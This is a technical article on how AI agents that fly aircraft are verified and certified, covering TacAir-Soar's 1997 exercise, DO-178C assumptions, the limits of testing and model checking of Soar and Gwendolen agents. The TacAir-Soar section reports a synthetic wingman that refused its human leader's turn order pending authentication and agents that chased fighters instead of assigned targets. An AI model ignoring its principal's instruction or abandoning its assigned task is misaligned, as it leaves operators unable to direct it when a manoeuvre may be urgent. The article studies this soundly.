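# Safety and verification of autonomous aircraft controlled by AI agents, from the 1990s to today

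## What an agent-controlled aircraft is

An agent-controlled aircraft is one whose software both chooses and carries out its manoeuvres. Such programs flew simulated fighters in military exercises in the 1990s, and by 2026 they were flying real jets. Engineers and regulators have decades of practice in showing that a wing, an engine or an autopilot is safe, but far less with software that chooses its own course of action. Nobody can list in advance every situation such a program will meet, and some programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The available methods for showing that they are safe are mathematical proof, simulation and flight testing, backed up in flight by automatic monitors and human supervisors. What each of these can establish depends a good deal on how the software works internally.

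### Agents, autopilots and learned components

An agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings and decides how to reach goals people have set. A conventional autopilot is not an agent. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to correct any deviation from them. If another aircraft is on that heading, the autopilot flies towards it. An agent flying to an airfield can change heading to avoid the other aircraft and return to its route later, without a human choosing either step.

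The boundary between automation and an agent is not perfectly sharp. Some Airbus airliners automatically fly the climb or descent that their collision-avoidance system commands. It makes sense to count this as automation, because it is one fixed response to one condition and the pilots make every other decision. A program with hundreds of such responses, and a procedure for choosing among them as its goals change, is an agent.

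Programmers have built agents in several ways. A rule-based agent makes decisions by following written if-then rules. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores three kinds of data: beliefs, which are statements about the world that may be false; desires, which are goals; and intentions, which are goals the agent is currently acting on. Written plans link the three. Under one plan, an agent might request an approach path if its goal is to land and it has the belief "runway clear". The two styles overlap, since rule-based agents also have goals. In both, an engineer can find the reason for a choice by reading the program, which matters for safety.

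A learned component is a part of the controller whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network reproduces a set of examples or scores well in simulated flights. The network may do a narrow job within a rule-based agent, such as detecting other aircraft in camera images, or it may choose the manoeuvres itself. In either role, engineers can inspect the network's parameters but won't find a stated reason for its output.

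### Two layers, and one command followed through them

Most designs split the software into two layers. The lower layer, called flight autonomy, includes the autopilot. It keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands such as a heading or a turn. The upper layer, called mission autonomy or sometimes the AI pilot, chooses the manoeuvres and sends commands to the lower layer.

Separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy is practical because they handle different kinds of information. Flight autonomy deals with quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and bank angle, for which engineers have long-established mathematics. Mission autonomy mostly deals with a limited set of distinct situations, and it usually depends on whether a sensor reading has crossed a limit rather than on the exact value.

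A small uncrewed survey aircraft might be flying towards a waypoint at 50 metres per second when another aircraft, 5 kilometres ahead, approaches head-on at the same speed. The two would meet in 50 seconds. The survey aircraft's radar measures the other aircraft's range and bearing, and tracking software uses these measurements to predict its path. When the predicted miss distance drops below a set limit, the software sends the agent only an alert that there is a conflict ahead.

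In the agent's plans, staying clear of traffic takes priority over reaching the waypoint, so the agent suspends the waypoint goal and selects a right turn, which the rules of the air prescribe for two aircraft meeting head-on. It passes that choice to a planner, a program that calculates routes. The planner works out how far to turn, checks the new path against terrain and airspace boundaries, and returns a heading 30 degrees to the right of the current one.

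Now flight autonomy takes over. For a level turn the rate of turn is

ω = g tan φ / v,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ the bank angle and v the speed. At 50 metres per second a bank of 20 degrees gives about 4 degrees of turn per second, so the new heading takes a little over 7 seconds to reach. The autopilot compares the measured bank with the 20 degrees it needs and deflects the ailerons, the hinged surfaces at the rear edge of the wings, until the two agree. If the other aircraft holds its course, the two pass about 1.2 kilometres apart. The tracker then withdraws the conflict and the agent takes up the waypoint goal again.

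A delay at any handover between programs matters. If the chain from radar to autopilot takes ten seconds longer, the aircraft pass roughly 270 metres closer together, even though each program has done its job correctly. If the radar never detects the other aircraft, the agent cannot react to it, however good its plans are.

### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. One requirement for the survey aircraft might be that the agent issues an avoidance heading within two seconds of a conflict report. Engineers can verify this by timing the software on thousands of simulated conflicts or, for some kinds of agent, with a mathematical proof.

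Validation means showing that the requirements, or the simulator used for the tests, fit the real task and the real world. A requirement that allows two seconds is reasonable for traffic 5 kilometres away, but two seconds is too long for a paraglider that the radar picks up at 400 metres, because the whole encounter lasts about as long as the turn. Similarly, if the simulated aircraft rolls into a turn faster than the real one, a perfect score in the simulator doesn't show that the real aircraft would do as well.

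Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance of the evidence that an aircraft, or a part of it, is safe for its intended use. The US Federal Aviation Administration might certify the survey aircraft for daylight flights over farmland, in light winds and below a set height. Those conditions make up its operating domain. An operator would have to submit new evidence to fly the same aircraft over a city.

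### TacAir-Soar and the exercise of 1997

The best-documented early agents to fly at scale flew simulated aircraft. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on TacAir-Soar in 1992, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA. The agency wanted simulated battles with about 50,000 vehicles, ships and aircraft, but it could afford only about 1,000 human participants. Existing computer-generated forces could perform simple manoeuvres but needed a human controller for anything complicated, and training a controller took about six months. TacAir-Soar was meant to provide simulated pilots that needed no controller.

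The researchers built it on Soar, a cognitive architecture. Such an architecture is a fixed set of memories and procedures, inspired by human thinking, to which a programmer adds the knowledge for a particular task. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) dates Soar's origin to the early 1980s. The agent's working memory holds its current picture of the world as small statements, each with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "contact 1, range, 60 kilometres". Each rule has conditions and actions. According to the official Soar manual, a rule fires, meaning its actions take effect, when the contents of working memory meet its conditions.

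Soar's rules fire in parallel, and most of them only contribute to a decision about which operator to select, whereas in many rule-based programs firing a rule means taking an action. An operator is an action such as a turn or a whole interception. In a simplified example from air combat, an agent is patrolling near its home airfield when two hostile aircraft appear on radar.

1. One rule has the conditions "contact is hostile" and "contact is heading for the airfield". It fires once for each contact and marks both as threats.
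2. Another rule has the conditions "mission is patrol" and "contact is a threat". It also fires twice, and proposes two operators: intercept contact 1, intercept contact 2.
3. A third rule compares the ranges and records a preference for the closer contact.
4. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
5. Further rules, whose conditions include the selected operator, carry it out.

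A proposal lasts only as long as its conditions hold. Laird gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when the path is clear. Once an obstacle comes within range, the rule no longer matches and the proposal disappears. This is useful in an aircraft because a decision does not persist after the facts behind it change. However, the decision procedure can choose at random when the preferences leave several operators equally acceptable. This makes the agent harder to test, because two runs from the same starting point may differ.

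Goals nest because most operators are too large to carry out in one step. When Soar has selected an operator and no rule can complete it directly, the architecture registers an impasse and opens a substate, a subordinate workspace with its own round of proposals and selections. In one TacAir-Soar interception the hierarchy went six levels deep:

- carry out the mission, which was to protect the home airfield for a set period;
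- intercept the intruders, until they were destroyed or had fled;
- use missiles against them;
- reach a position from which a missile could hit;
- gain lateral separation, a distance of about 10 kilometres to one side of the opponent's line of flight;
- turn, by issuing a new heading.

Once the aircraft had gained 10 kilometres of separation, the agent dropped that goal and the turn beneath it, and adopted the goal of maintaining separation. The four levels above did not change. If the intruders fled, the agent dropped the interception and everything below it at once.

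Soar treats gaps in its knowledge in the same way. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of agent designs, explains that a tie, a conflict or a missing choice also produces an impasse, and that Soar can compile the solution into a new rule for later use. TacAir-Soar's developers made little use of this kind of learning. They tried to write enough expert knowledge into the rules that the agent would not have to stop and deliberate during a fight.

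By early 1995 this had taken about 1,700 rules and some 200 operators. The plan for 1997 was to expand to 16 types of mission and as many as 50 types of aircraft. Soar limited the design by allowing only one active hierarchy of goals. If an agent was manoeuvring to fire and also had to interpret an opponent's sudden turn, it had to place the interpretation below the manoeuvre in that hierarchy, where any change higher up deleted it. The developers worked around this by keeping such side tasks very short.

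The agent's work stopped at the last item in the hierarchy, the new heading. TacAir-Soar sent commands for heading, speed, altitude and rate of turn to a battlefield simulator called ModSAF, which moved the aircraft. In the terms above, TacAir-Soar was mission autonomy, and ModSAF stood in for both flight autonomy and the aircraft. The simulated radar had limits on what it could detect, but the agent received detections as numbers and symbols, so it never had to interpret an image.

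The agents had a first large trial in November 1994, during a four-day exercise that linked 19 sites in the United States and Europe. They shot down human pilots in flight simulators more than once. Surface-to-air missile batteries that the developers had not known about shot down some of the agents.

The main event was the Synthetic Theater of War 1997, an operational training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, AI Magazine, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. The agents flew over 95 per cent of their 722 assigned sorties. They worked from high-level orders, coordinated with one another and with humans, and accepted new orders in flight. Jones and colleagues thought the innovation lay mainly in scale and integration. This seems fair, since few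 of the individual abilities were new but no earlier system had combined them for two days across an air force.

### Believable is not the same as safe

The developers aimed for believable, humanlike behaviour because trainees had to react to the simulated aircraft as they would to crewed aircraft. They added delays where the agents responded faster than a human could. An agent could lose its fight and still count as a success if it lost in the way a human pilot might.

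In *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison describe follow-up exercises at an Air Force laboratory in Arizona in 1998. They write that a key government requirement was for such forces to be "indistinguishable from a human". As evidence that the agents met this standard, they cite a trainee who lost his flight leader, joined up with an agent's aircraft by mistake and flew alongside it until a controller stepped in. This single incident concerns how an aircraft looked from the next cockpit, and has little bearing on what the agent would have done in an emergency.

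Some of the agents' behaviour in the same exercises was believable but unwanted. In the first two days the agents shot down more aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues considered this a mixed result because agents chasing enemy fighters were not attacking their assigned targets. In another session a human leader ordered his synthetic wingman to turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The agent asked for an authentication code and kept flying straight. It was following the procedure for directives it did not recognise, and a human wingman might have done the same. In real airspace, the turn might have been urgent because of traffic ahead.

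To check the agents' behaviour, the developers linked rules to the military doctrine and expert interviews behind them, which supports verification against doctrine. They also built displays that let an observer inspect the agent's decisions as it made them. Experienced pilots judged the results, which supports validation for training. None of these checks involved searching all the situations the rules could lead to for one in which the agent does something dangerous. Proofs of that sort came later, for Soar programs and for BDI agents.

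The number of sorties doesn't show that the system is safe either. Over 95 per cent of the 722 sorties were flown, which is at least 686. Even if none of them contained an unsafe act, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 229 sorties. This is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, from the standard statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, and it applies only to similar sorties in the same simulator. That rate would be tolerable in a training tool, where a collision only means a restart, but unacceptable for an aircraft that shares the sky with airliners.

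Later agents did the same job as TacAir-Soar, but mostly without its code. In August 2020 a neural network from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights that DARPA staged. In December 2022 trained agents flew a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. By 2026 mission autonomy software was flying uncrewed jets such as the YFQ-42A, a General Atomics prototype for the US Air Force. One of those jets crashed the same year.

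## What aircraft certification assumes, and where agents break the assumptions

Regulators want catastrophic failures on an airliner to be so rare that nobody expects one in the working life of the whole fleet. No flight-test programme is long enough to show that software meets this standard, so certification relies on an argument about how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. That argument has four premises, and software that chooses its own manoeuvres weakens each of them.

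### The target of one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures on large aircraft by their worst effect. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the acceptable probability of each such failure at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. Generally, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable the fault is.

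The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure originated with Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident from system faults per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed to it have been acceptably safe in service, but warns that it applies only to hazards that statistics can describe and is not a goal for accident rates. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers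 over congested areas.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After a clean run of n hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The same rule gave one in 229 for TacAir-Soar's sorties. For a bound of one in a billion per hour, n must be about 3 billion hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years of continuous flight, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fix the fault, the program has changed and the count starts again.

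In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times stricter, of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in 10 billion hours. They calculated that at that rate, even with 10,000 copies of a system on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

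Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to use a reliability growth model, which projects how much more reliable a program will become as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Projecting that trend to the target, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

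The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, then at one execution per second the majority is wrong about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could be wrong as often as once in 100 hours. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, produced far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same data also seem likely to fail together, since they all lack training on the same situations.

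Butler and Finelli doubted that testing faster than real time would help, because flight software already used most of its computer's capacity and somebody had to judge whether each output was correct. The first reason is weaker now. Ten thousand simulations running at 100 times real speed would log 3 billion hours in about four months. But the bound would apply to real flights only as far as the simulator matched them.

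Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and liked neither. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Aviation gave up on measuring software reliability. Its software standard offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

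### The argument behind DO-178C

That standard is DO-178C, which an industry committee completed in 2011 and which the FAA recognises as an acceptable way to develop airborne software. Before applying it, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which sets how rigorous the work must be.

| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Parts of the code that tests must exercise |
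|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | every outcome of every decision |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | every statement |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | D | no requirement |

A level is not a measured failure rate. Level A software has been through the most demanding process, and engineers then treat it as good enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. DO-178C itself gives little explanation of why the process should produce safe software. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, tried in 2012 to reconstruct the reasoning. Together with the FAA's rules on what a crew may be expected to do, it comes to four premises:

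1. Engineers can write down the intended behaviour in advance, including everything that safety requires.
2. Every piece of code traces to a requirement.
3. Test coverage of the code shows that nothing unintended remains in it.
4. A qualified pilot handles what the requirements leave out.

This approach has a strong record. Holloway noted that, as of 2012, nobody had attributed a fatal accident on a commercial aircraft to a software error. But Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argued that such standards work in conservative fields, where new systems resemble earlier ones and standards can incorporate lessons from them. A good record with autopilots is therefore weak evidence that the approach will work for agents.

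### Writing down the intended behaviour

DO-178C takes the safety requirements as given. An earlier process sets them, under other guidance. Holloway points out that if the requirements include everything that safety needs, a program that meets them is safe. This inference is valid, but it gives no protection when a requirement is missing or wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software was working as designed when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor.

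An agent makes complete requirements much harder to write. One sentence can specify what the survey aircraft should do when one other aircraft approaches head-on. But if the agent's choice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a second aircraft, whether the battery is low and whether the radio link is working, there are about a million combinations. Programmers of rule-based agents write general rules instead of a requirement for each case, and leave the agent to combine the rules, which is the reason for having an agent. The agent can then follow its rules correctly and still do something unwanted, as the synthetic wingman did when it asked for an authentication code after its leader ordered a turn.

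Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, defined the reliability of a planning system as the probability that it plans and carries out a response before its deadline. They observed that such a system can fail even with every bug removed, because of the nature of planning programs. A route planner with no errors might still be searching when the aircraft needs to turn.

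Designers often cannot state the requirement for a learned component in terms of its inputs. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a runway. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, add that even a precise specification would not be enough, because the component's behaviour depends largely on its training data and conventional testing would take infeasibly long.

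Engineers can set limits on an agent without specifying every choice it makes. For example, they can require it to stay at least 150 metres from other aircraft, above the terrain and inside a set boundary. A short list of measurable limits is much easier to complete than a description of good flying, and run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the agent, depends on such a list. Somebody still has to decide which limit to relax when traffic on one side and a hill on the other make it impossible to respect them all.

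### Tracing code to requirements

Under DO-178C, an engineer can start from any requirement and find the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. The engineer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement it implements. Code without a requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for.

Hand-written rules can meet this demand fairly well. TacAir-Soar's developers linked rules to the doctrine and interviews behind them, and a similar record could link rules to safety requirements. The links would show why each rule was there, but not how 1,700 rules behave together. Unless the developers switched off that kind of learning, Soar could also compile new rules during a flight, and those would have no such record.

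Neural networks meet this demand poorly. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) give three reasons in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. A network may have millions of parameters, and different subsets of them matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of one parameter on the output. The parameter values come from training examples, whereas an engineer derives the constants in a conventional controller from physics or a requirement. And the network's intermediate results often don't correspond to anything a person can name.

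Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous aircraft company Xwing, propose tracing the data instead. The network's developers would record every version of the training set, its labels and the training settings. A separate team would keep a certification set that the developers never see. This would catch some serious mistakes, such as testing a network on the images it learned from. A regulator could also confirm exactly which network passed the tests. This is still a weaker kind of tracing, since even a complete history of how the parameters arose doesn't show what a given parameter is for.

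### Covering the code with tests

DO-178C uses test coverage to look for code that does not come from any requirement. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the program those tests ran. If a part never ran, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

At Level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the survey aircraft must turn away if there is a conflict and either the radio link is lost or the supervisor has not replied. A single test in which it turns would execute the statement. Covering both outcomes of the decision takes two tests. The Level A measure requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four:

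| Conflict | Link lost | No reply | Turn away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

There are eight combinations in all. According to Holloway, the committee behind the standard wanted Level A tests to explore the logic fully, but recognised that this was impractical and chose this measure as a compromise.

The compromise is less convincing for a rule-based agent. The Soar program that matches and fires rules is ordinary code, and the rules are data it reads. Tests could cover all of that code while leaving most of the rules unused, so engineers would have to measure coverage of the rules as well. Even then, they would learn little about how rules interact from testing each rule once. A set of 1,700 rules contains about 1.4 million pairs, and some unwanted behaviour occurs only when three or more rules fire in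 a particular order.

Engineers learn almost nothing from measuring code coverage in a neural network. The code that runs a typical network repeatedly multiplies numbers, adds them and applies a simple function, so one camera image can exercise nearly all of it. Any unintended behavior comes from the parameters, and the same lines of code would run whether the parameters were good or dangerous.

Defenders of learned components reply that a network can at least behave consistently under test. Durand and colleagues consider only networks whose parameters stay fixed after training and which always give the same output for the same input. A test engineer can repeat a failed test exactly, repair the network and run the whole set again. In this respect, a fixed network may be easier to test than a Soar agent that chooses at random between equally good operators. Fixing the parameters also answers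 one of Baheri and colleagues' objections, that learning systems can change their behaviour in operation, but the objection still applies to systems that keep learning. Adaptive systems have long faced this objection. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that after five decades of research no truly adaptive flight controller had entered commercial use, and blamed the certification process.

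Repeatability does not help with inputs that nobody has tested. Even an 8-by-8-pixel grey image with 256 shades has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible versions, too many to test. With conventional code, an engineer can often argue that all speeds between two limits follow the same path through the program, and so test only a few. That argument is weaker for neural networks, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

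Statistical testing can fill part of the gap if the network's role is limited enough. In an illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, a network that fails to detect a runway causes a major failure, which is allowed once in 10,000 approaches. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 approaches without a failure would support that rate, if they were a fair sample of real approaches. The allowed rate is this high because the network does not operate the controls, and conventional software bounds and monitors its output. A network that chose the manoeuvres, with no other system to catch a fatal mistake, would again need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

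### The pilot who handles the rest

Designers of crewed aircraft may count on the crew to deal with some failures. Under the FAA guidance, they must show that the aircraft gives a warning and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If the action needs no exceptional skill and the workload is not excessive, designers treat the action as done in their analysis. The FAA does not ask for the probability of pilot error, because it considers such estimates infeasible.

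So the calculation treats the human as a component that works whenever the task is reasonable. The 737 MAX crashes showed how much can depend on this assumption, since the crews did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed they would. A law Congress passed in 2020 led the FAA to emphasise in its current guidance that manufacturers should document pilots' response times. Pilots also do work that no analysis lists, such as smelling smoke, noticing an odd vibration, or distrusting an instrument that conflicts with the view outside.

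In an agent-controlled aircraft, software takes over much of that work. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, in *Certification considerations for adaptive systems*, describe planned uncrewed aircraft whose algorithms make high-level decisions that pilots normally make. The designers then need requirements for handling situations that the other requirements don't cover, which is much harder than specifying an autopilot. They can assign part of this work to a remote supervisor, but the supervisor sees only what the sensors and the radio link deliver, and may lose the link when the aircraft most needs help.

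Some of the dependence on a pilot is hard to spot. The Australian military's aviation regulator, DASA, warns in *Certified Category UAS* that engine requirements written for crewed aircraft may implicitly rely on the crew to observe something and act on it. Its design rules for releasing weapons or other stores therefore forbid designers from relying on anything an on-board pilot would normally notice or do.

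Leaving the pilot out helps the safety analysis in one way, because nobody on board can die. DASA accepts that an engine failure on an uncrewed aircraft may no longer count as catastrophic, so designers might relax some engine requirements. This helps most over empty land, because over a city or near airliners the aircraft can still kill people on the ground or in other aircraft.

### Where the NATO standard stops

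NATO's airworthiness code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4671, explicitly excludes part of this problem. The code, which adapts European rules for small crewed aircraft, is set out in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)*. It does not cover "non-deterministic flight", which it defines as flight where the profiles are not pre-determined or the aircraft's actions "are not predictable to the UA [unmanned aircraft] crew". The April 2019 edition was still current in July 2026.

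NATO's definition of "non-deterministic" depends on what the crew can predict. Programmers call a program deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, as a fixed neural network does. Such a network can still surprise the person supervising it, and so can a rule-based agent with no randomness. A trained network therefore does not fall within the code just because it is deterministic in the programmer's sense.

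DASA accepts the code's third edition with additions of its own. It explains that the code covers an aircraft that flies a programmed route home when it loses its radio link, because the crew knows beforehand what it will do, but not one that works out its own response in ways the remote pilot or air traffic control cannot predict. The code might or might not cover the survey aircraft's avoidance turn, depending on how many responses its agent can choose from. The radar and software for detecting traffic are a separate question, because the code also leaves out requirements for sensing and avoiding other aircraft.

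Matters that fall under these exclusions can still be approved. NATO expects national authorities to approve them by other means. Standards for machine learning and proposals to license autonomy much as pilots are licensed are attempts to provide those means. DASA's rule requires the applicant to propose design requirements for the unpredictable behaviour and get the regulator to approve them. The proposal need only cover behaviour that could directly harm airworthiness, but that may be most of what an agent does if it chooses the manoeuvres.

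## Proving what an agent will decide

When an agent's choice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer can check what the agent decides in all of the roughly one million combinations. This is practical for rule-based and BDI agents because they mostly deal with distinct situations and follow a written program. In 2011, the committee behind DO-178C published a supplement accommodating mathematical methods of this kind. For agents, researchers have mainly used model checking, an automatic search of every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach.

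### How model checking works

A state is a complete description of the program at one moment. For a BDI agent, it includes every belief, every goal and the plan the agent is carrying out. The checker begins with the initial state and a property the engineer has written.

1. It tests whether the property holds so far.
2. It works out every state that could come next. There are several whenever something outside the program can vary, such as whether the radar reports traffic.
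3. It follows each branch in turn, and goes back to try another when it reaches the end of a run or a state it has already visited.
4. If the property fails, it stops and prints the path that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If it runs out of states first, the property holds for every possible run.

Dennis, who co-designed a language for BDI agents called Gwendolen, gives the example of a decision-maker that receives two facts: whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path. The property to prove is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. A tester could try all four combinations of these facts by hand. But the facts may change while the agent is carrying out a plan, and over ten decisions there are about a million possible sequences. A checker doesn't need to run each sequence separately, because many lead to the same state, which it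 examines only once. It also handles random choices, which make a Soar agent awkward to test, by following every option.

The main limit is the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double it, so 40 facts allow about a trillion states. Engineers call this growth the state explosion, and they reduce it by simplifying what the agent receives. Instead of another aircraft's distance, heading and speed, the agent might get only the fact "separation is safe". Engineers then cannot use the checker to prove anything about distances.

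### "Always" and "eventually"

Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The two basic operators are □, read "always", and ◇, read "eventually", which means now or at some later point.

| Formula | Meaning | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| □ p | p is true in every state from now on | a run that reaches a state where p is false |
| ◇ p | p is true now or later | a run that ends, or loops for ever, without p becoming true |
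| □◇ p | p keeps coming true, however long the run | a run in which p stops coming true after some point |
| □(p → ◇ q) | whenever p is true, q is true then or later | a run in which p is true and q never follows |

For the survey aircraft, "always at least 150 metres from other aircraft" is a □ property, and "eventually landed" is a ◇ property. The last formula in the table sets no deadline for q. It is also automatically true if p never happens, so an agent that never learns of any traffic satisfies every formula that begins "if there is traffic".

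For agents, researchers add an operator B, for "believes". B(intruder) is true when the agent has stored "intruder" as a belief. Similar operators cover goals, intentions and actions.

### Translating Soar for flight clearance

Engineers at the British defence company QinetiQ applied model checking to Soar agents to get autonomous aircraft cleared for flight. O'Halloran (2008), in *How to Soar with CSP*, split the task into validating that the agent is safe and verifying that the software on the aircraft implements that agent. A prototype translator turned Soar programs into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language for processes that run side by side and interact through shared events. The translation was then examined with a model checker called FDR2. Engineers typically write the requirement as a CSP process too, and FDR2 checks whether it permits every sequence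 of events the agent can produce.

The work covered only a subset of Soar designed for formal analysis. O'Halloran's one-page summary does not list what the subset leaves out, but full Soar has features that would make a proof difficult. It can compile new rules while it runs, and a proof would not cover a rule learned in flight because it covers only the rules that existed when the checker ran. Soar can also nest substates. If every impasse can open a substate that reaches its own impasse, the number of states has no fixed limit and the checker may never finish. A subset meant for proof would probably have to remove or restrict both features.

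QinetiQ also produced a verifiable implementation of these agents on a configurable chip. This matters because a proof about an agent's CSP translation applies to an aircraft only if the translator and the flight hardware both preserve the agent's behaviour.

Later projects translated Soar for other checkers, such as Uppaal in *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent*. Davis describes a prototype Soar co-pilot from Collins Aerospace in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. The team flew it in a simulator with a model of the AW609 tilt-rotor and translated it for the checker nuXmv. They then let the agent learn how early a pilot wants to be warned about a possibly unreliable sensor, and proved each requirement again for the new version. An agent that learns can therefore still be proved to meet its requirements, at least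 when it learns only a warning threshold.

It is less clear whether these translations will work for large agents. *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (Gunetti, 2011) reports that TacAir-Soar grew to 5,200 rules. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) turns Soar programs into state machines for checking, but it starts from a textbook agent that can be hungry, thirsty or both, and can eat or drink.

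### Gwendolen, Agent JPF and the 23 properties

Researchers at the University of Liverpool took the other route and wrote an aircraft agent in a language designed for verification. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, picked three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

- turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on;
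- make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise;
- do not taxi without permission.

Researchers first modelled a simple agent for SPIN, a standard model checker, which confirmed each rule in milliseconds. They then wrote a more capable agent, with 44 plans, in the programming language Gwendolen, and each check took minutes or hours.

A Gwendolen plan has a triggering event, a guard that must be true for the plan to run, and a list of deeds. In one plan from the 2011 agent, the trigger is a new goal to handle an approaching object and the guard is the belief that the aircraft is in normal flight. The deeds replace the old direction with "right" and add the belief that the aircraft is in emergency avoidance.

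The checks were slow because the checker, Agent JPF, runs the real agent program, together with the Java software that interprets it, inside a modified version of Java that can go back and try another branch. A single step of the agent can take millions of Java instructions. But checking the program itself avoids the risk that an engineer's model differs from it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason for still using Gwendolen and Agent JPF, and adds that the check happens before operation, so it does not slow the agent down.

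By 2014 the Liverpool agent, called the Executive, could take a simulated uncrewed aircraft from the parking ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It polled seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and the detect-and-avoid sensor. Polling stopped the subsystems from flooding the agent with messages, and also kept the number of states down. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, list 23 properties of this agent. Eight formalise Rules of the Air, with one rule appearing twice. The other 15 concern airmanship, meaning what people expect of a competent pilot whether or not a rule requires it, and draw on interviews with experts. Four of the 23 show how the researchers turned duties into formulas:

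| Duty | What the checker proved | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi only with permission | always, if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | whether the planned route stays within the clearance |
| Pay attention to air traffic control | again and again, the agent believes it has polled the radio subsystem | whether it obeys the instructions |
| Check fuel before taxiing | always, when the agent orders a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level | whether the fuel is enough |
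| Re-plan when airspace closes | always, if the agent believes there is a closure notice, it eventually believes it has started a diversion | whether the diversion avoids the closed area |

Seven of the airmanship properties concern only polling. They are useful, since an agent that stops checking its fuel is dangerous, but they establish less than the phrase "pays attention" suggests.

### One formula for three rules

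The property at the centre of the collision-avoidance work is

□( B(intruder) → ◇ B(emergency-avoid phase) ).

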